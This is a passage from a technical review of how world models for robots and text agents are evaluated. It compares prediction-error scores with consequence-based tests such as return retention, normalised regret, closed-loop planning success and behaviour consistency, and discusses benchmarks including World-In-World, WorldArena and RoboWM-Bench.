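$$S=G_4G_5G_6\,\big(0.2\,S_4+0.2\,S_5+0.2\,S_6+0.4\,S_7\big)$$

Each $G$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so failing any gate makes the total zero. For tabletop robots, the example thresholds require the model to order at least 70% of action effects and 75% of policy pairs correctly. They also limit the average gap between predicted success probabilities and real success rates to 0.15.

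By these thresholds, model C fails on both ranking and calibration. Model D identifies the best of the four policies but fails on calibration because its success rates are off by 0.20. The calibration threshold makes sense if the robot has to decide whether an attempt is worth the risk, but it is too strict for someone who only wants to choose among finished policies. Yu and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and want each field to set its own thresholds before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a result.

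### What published work measures

The same paper surveys recent studies, about forty of which use world models to train policies, evaluate them, turn predicted videos into actions or generate training data. The two most common kinds of evidence are error on recorded futures (level 1) and the final success of a policy (level 7). Many papers report only these two and nothing from the levels between. If the final policy succeeds, the reader can't tell how much the world model contributed, because the reward, the optimiser and the choice of data also affect the result.

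Only about a dozen of these works check whether the model ranks fixed policies correctly, and essentially none measures the exploitability gap. Yu and colleagues counted the metrics recorded in their own tables and did not audit every appendix, so the exact numbers may change. Still, the lack of exploitation tests is striking because researchers have known about model exploitation for years.

For real robots, where trials are expensive, the paper proposes a smaller set of tests:

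1. On a few tabletop tasks, reset the scene to the same state, try different actions and compare the effects with the model's predictions.
2. Run three to five policies of clearly different strength in the model and in reality, and compare the success rates and rankings.
3. Execute the plans that the model scores highest and record whether they work.

The third test is cheap and would reveal gross exploitation, but a few plans cannot show how large the exploitability gap is in general.

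### Acting in reality on predicted images

An alternative is to keep the policy fixed and change only what it sees. Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from an AI company, did this in its first version in June 2026. A trained policy first plays normally and earns an average return $R_1$. It then plays again as follows:

1. The policy sees the model's predicted image instead of the real one and chooses an action.
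2. The software executes that action in both the real environment and the model.
3. Only the reward from the real environment counts.

The new return is $R_2$, and the score is the *return retention* $R_2/R_1$. If a policy's return is 500 with real images and 400 with predicted ones, retention is 0.8.

Even a perfect model can diverge from a random environment by chance, so at fixed intervals the software gives the model the real observations up to that point. The policy still acts only on the model's prediction of the next image.

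This design has no planner that could exploit the model. It also avoids the problem that agents trained inside a world model can earn high returns with an unreliable model by learning to stay away from situations where the model is wrong. The test takes little compute because it needs only one model prediction per real step, whereas a sampling planner needs around 10,000 candidate rollouts per step, according to Reka.

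Retention reveals little about a model when the policy hardly uses its observations, because such a policy would keep its return with almost any model. The benchmark therefore supplies trained policies. The score also covers only the situations that one policy reaches, so it provides little evidence of how well the model predicts the alternatives a planner would consider.

A later version of Reka's *WorldModelGym*, with a public leaderboard since July 28, 2026, tests choices instead. From a given state, the model predicts the total reward of five action sequences, four similar ones and a random one, and the software picks the sequence with the highest prediction. The real returns are already known, so the score is

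$$\text{normalised regret}=\frac{\text{best return}-\text{return of the chosen sequence}}{\text{best return}-\text{return of the random sequence}}.$$

In one example, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences actually earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. A model that picks the second-best sequence scores $(620-272)/(620-33)\approx0.59$, about the same as the 0.58 average from guessing blindly. A score of 1 means choosing the random sequence, which earns 33 and is much worse than the average result of guessing among the five.

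A blind guess finds the best sequence one time in five, so the benchmark reports the error in predicted rewards as a second score, which helps separate good predictions from lucky choices. Unlike the first version, the new version requires models to predict rewards. It is open-loop, and Reka acknowledges that it doesn't capture how an agent would behave over a long run of decisions.

### Planning in a closed loop

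*World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested video models as part of a complete agent. One component proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and another picks the best plan. The agent carries out that plan, observes the result and repeats the process. The four tasks were identifying partly hidden objects, finding the place where a photo was taken, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm.

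World models helped most with tasks that mainly involve moving a camera. When a vision-language model proposed the plans, object identification rose from 50.3% without a world model to 64.8% with the best one. On the robot arm, the best model raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the difficulty of predicting contact and motion.

Models that generated more attractive images did not reliably do better. Success was more closely related to what the paper calls controllability, which is how well the generated views match the real views after the same actions. Further training on recordings of actions and their results also helped. It raised one model, Wan2.1, from a 38.2% to a 45.1% success rate at finding the place shown in a photo.

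However, controllability is a prediction error, which the researchers computed from the perceptual distance between predicted and real images. The result is therefore evidence against judging a model by how good its images look, but it supports measuring how accurately the model predicts the effects of the actions the agent will take.

### Visual scores and task success

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, compared visual and practical scores for 14 models of two-armed robots. They combined 16 measures of video quality into one score and compared it with three other results:

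| Compared with the video score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Human ratings of the videos | 0.825 |
| Success of policies trained on generated data | 0.600 |
| Success when the model plans the robot's actions | 0.360 |

The video score reflects human preferences well but planning success poorly. However, the training-data and planning tests included only six models. With so few, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.36 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be negative, near zero or strongly positive.

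The individual results are more convincing than the correlation. As a planner, TesserAct succeeded 1% of the time at adjusting a bottle, the worst of the six models, and 35% of the time at clicking a bell, the best. So even a ranking by practical success depends on the task and on how the models are used. On the bell task, policies trained on data from RoboMaster succeeded 68% of the time, slightly more than the 66% with real data, but RoboMaster succeeded only 20% of the time as a planner.

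Shang and colleagues also used two world models, CtrlWorld and Cosmos-Predict 2.5, to evaluate five existing policies. CtrlWorld's estimates correlated strongly with results in the simulator, while Cosmos-Predict 2.5's correlated less strongly. Both models overestimated success, possibly because their training data contained too many successful examples. Correlation alone would not have revealed this, because a constant error does not affect it.

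*RoboWM-Bench* converts generated videos into robot actions and executes them in a simulator. Videos from every model scored almost perfectly on PAI-Bench, a test of plausibility, but their execution results varied widely. Actions taken from Wan 2.6's videos of a human hand putting an object in a drawer succeeded 80% of the time, but those taken from its videos of a robot arm doing the same task never succeeded.

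The benchmark also checks intermediate steps, which shows where a video goes wrong. In the robot drawer task, Wan 2.6 reached the object in 30% of cases but never lifted it. Each task has ten starting positions, so these percentages are rough.

### Consequences in text environments

Text environments need a different test, because a page of text can be almost entirely right and still leave out the one item that matters. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, a study with Microsoft researchers, used language models to predict the next page of a simulated online shop. They took real pages and removed either irrelevant products or the product the agent was about to select:

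| Similarity to the real page (1 is best) | Irrelevant products missing | Target product missing |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| BERTScore, a measure of similar meaning | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour consistency | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The first three measures prefer the page without the target, since it has lost less text. *Behaviour consistency* asks for predicted text that leads an agent to act as it would on the real page. To measure it, the researchers take the next action in the log, $a^*$, and have a fixed language model estimate its probability given the predicted state $\hat s$ and given the real state $s$. The training reward is

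$$R=-\big|\bar\ell(a^*\mid\hat s)-\bar\ell(a^*\mid s)\big|,$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The best possible reward is zero. The absolute value means that a page also loses points for making the right action too obvious, as an overly easy simulator would.

Training with this reward barely changed ordinary accuracy. The share of pages predicted exactly rose from 79.05% to 79.19%. Huang and colleagues then let agents act inside the world model and replayed the same actions in the real shop. Of the tasks an agent could solve when acting in the real shop, they measured the share that the replayed actions also solved. For one small agent, this share rose from 0.345 to 0.483. That agent could solve only 29 of the 200 tasks in the real shop, so the increase is four tasks, from 10 to 14.

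Retraining the world model helped much more when the researchers used it to grade weak agents in a text adventure than when they used it for planning. For the weakest agent, the original model marked 85 of 200 tasks as successes when the agent had failed them. The retrained model made this error on 19. Planning success rose from 24.0% to 25.5% for one agent and from 26.0% to 26.5% for another, gains of three tasks and one task out of 200.

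Behaviour consistency depends on the language model that judges the actions. When the researchers replaced that model, the small agent's share returned to 0.345 in one case and reached 0.379 in another. The measure can also miss an error that the judging model doesn't react to, even if the error would mislead a more careful agent. Huang and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the results.

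### Scores that mix the model with everything around it

A closed-loop score belongs to a whole system. In World-In-World, a small change to the component that picks the plan had a larger effect than a change of world model. The task was to find where a photo was taken, in 144 episodes:

| World model | Vision-language model picks the plan | Closest image to the goal wins |
|---|---|---|
| SVD | 43.1% | 47.9% |
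| Wan2.1 | 45.1% | 48.6% |

Switching the rule gained SVD seven episodes, while replacing SVD with Wan2.1 gained three under the first rule and one under the second. SVD's benefit also depended on the component that proposes plans. On the robot arm, SVD added 2 percentage points to one proposal method and 20.7 to another, which rose from 24.0% to 44.7%.

The choice of reward also affects results when people train policies inside a world model. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies in seven world models with three kinds of reward and tested them in the real simulator. With Cosmos-Predict 2.5, success on the bell task was 67% with a learned reward and 54% with a reward from a vision-language model. The ranking of the seven models changed less, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96 across the rewards, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the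 scores.

A planner can also score predictions at the wrong time. Many planners search over $H$ steps but execute only the first $K$ before planning again. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) shows that scoring only the state after $H$ steps can make a usable model look bad. Suppose a robot plans five steps and executes one. A plan that waits two steps and then reaches the goal at step five scores as well as one that starts moving immediately. The robot may choose to wait, plan again, and wait again.

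Scoring the state after $K$ steps instead fixed the results on two standard tasks, PushT and TwoRoom. Summing the scores along the whole path fixed the results on much of a broader set of tasks. On a harder version of TwoRoom, where the direct route is misleading, planning with the best single score in latent space reached 26.5% success, while a planner that moved between intermediate waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%. Vesessook and Yang recommend that benchmarks report how often the agent replans, which predicted step it scores and how it turns the plan into actions.

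### Replacing one part with the truth

Testers can separate some of these effects by replacing one component with a perfect version and leaving the rest alone. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, did this in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At each step, a fixed policy proposed four actions. A world model predicted what the agent would observe after each one, and a *critic*, a network that estimates the chance of eventual success, scored the predicted situations. The agent took the action with the best score. The researchers varied only what the critic saw, and tested each version on 274 games:

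| What the critic saw after each action | Success |
|---|---|
| No critic: the most frequent proposal wins | 56.9% |
| Predictions of an untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Predictions of the trained world model | 66.4% |
| The true observation and updated list of possible actions | 70.4% |

A perfect world model would therefore add only 4 points, or 11 games. The agent fails almost 30% of games even when given the exact result of every proposed action, so most of the remaining failures come from the proposals or the critic. The critic is a plausible cause because, when one action was really better than another, it ranked the two correctly only 57% of the time, although it was right in 11 of the 12 clearest cases.

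Most of those 4 points may come from an outdated list of possible actions. The world model predicts the new observation but leaves the list as it was before the step. In another replacement, the researchers gave the critic the true observation with the old list, and success was 65.3%, about the same as with the model's own prediction. Better predictions of the observation alone might therefore not help. The content of the observations still matters, because removing newly discovered objects from the true observations reduced success to 59.1%.

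These good results depended on data that most logs don't contain. In this experiment, 44% of the world model's training examples showed the results of actions that the policy had proposed but not chosen.

The same method can check the other parts of a test. When *RoboWM-Bench* converted real videos of successful attempts to robot actions, the actions succeeded for 97.1% of the human-hand videos and 95.7% of the robot videos. The conversion therefore causes few failures when the video is good. It may cause more with generated videos, whose distorted arms differ from anything in the real recordings.

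In *WorldArena 2.0*, a robot controller succeeded 66% of the time when given the true future images, 32% with no future images and 33% with the images in shuffled order. The controller therefore uses the future images it is given, so a better world model could help it. If the three rates had been equal, the controller's success rate could not have been used to judge the world model.

Replacement can understate the value of a better model when components have adapted to one another. For example, a critic trained on a model's blurry predictions may do worse with sharp, real images. Replacement also requires knowing what every candidate action would have done, so it works mainly in simulators.

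### Few trials, few policies and public tests

Trials on real robots are expensive, so evaluations tend to use few of them and the results are noisy. Jin and colleagues ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. With 5 successes in 10 trials, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 24% to 76%. With no successes in 10, it runs from 0% to 28%. Reliably distinguishing a policy that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time takes roughly 360 trials of each.

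Simulators allow more trials, but their results may not carry over to real robots. Jin and colleagues found only a weak link between success in the simulator and on a real robot, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. The simulated tasks involved bottles and bells, while the real ones were pouring water and wiping a table. Simulation also takes computing time. Training a policy inside one of the video models took up to 28.8 minutes per round on two high-end graphics processors, and the study ran each combination of model, task and reward only once.

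A ranking result also holds only for the policies tested. The five policies that Shang and colleagues ranked had the same design but were trained on different amounts of data, from 10% to 100% of the dataset, which makes them fairly easy to rank. Two policies of similar strength that fail in different ways would be harder to rank, and an optimiser may find policies unlike any of the five.

Developers can also tune their models to a public benchmark, whether it measures images or decisions. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks and objects hidden until the final evaluation and testing on kinds of policy the developers haven't seen. A related problem is that *WorldArena 2.0* reports the highest success each policy reached during training. This favours lucky measurements and makes the gains look larger than a user should expect.

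### When prediction error is the better diagnostic

Consequence tests are poor at locating an error. In ALFWorld, the success rate of 66.4% does not show what the world model gets wrong, but its prediction errors do. The model was exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. A developer can conclude that the model has learned the rules of the game but cannot reliably predict what is inside closed cupboards, so more training on the rules would help little.

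Prediction error also remains informative when the models under comparison all pass or all fail. In Huang and colleagues' text adventure, the actions the strongest agent took in either world model completed every task when replayed in the real game, but 64.7% of one model's predictions were exactly right, compared with 73.1% of the other's. In *WorldArena 2.0*, policies trained on data from three of the six models never completed a task on the real robot. Their success rates can't show which of the three models is closest to working, but the error in the predicted position of the gripper or the object could.

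An easily computed prediction score can also replace a more demanding closed-loop test once someone has shown that the two agree for the task. Yu and colleagues accept such substitutes if people check them first. The check needs repeating when the planner or the task changes.
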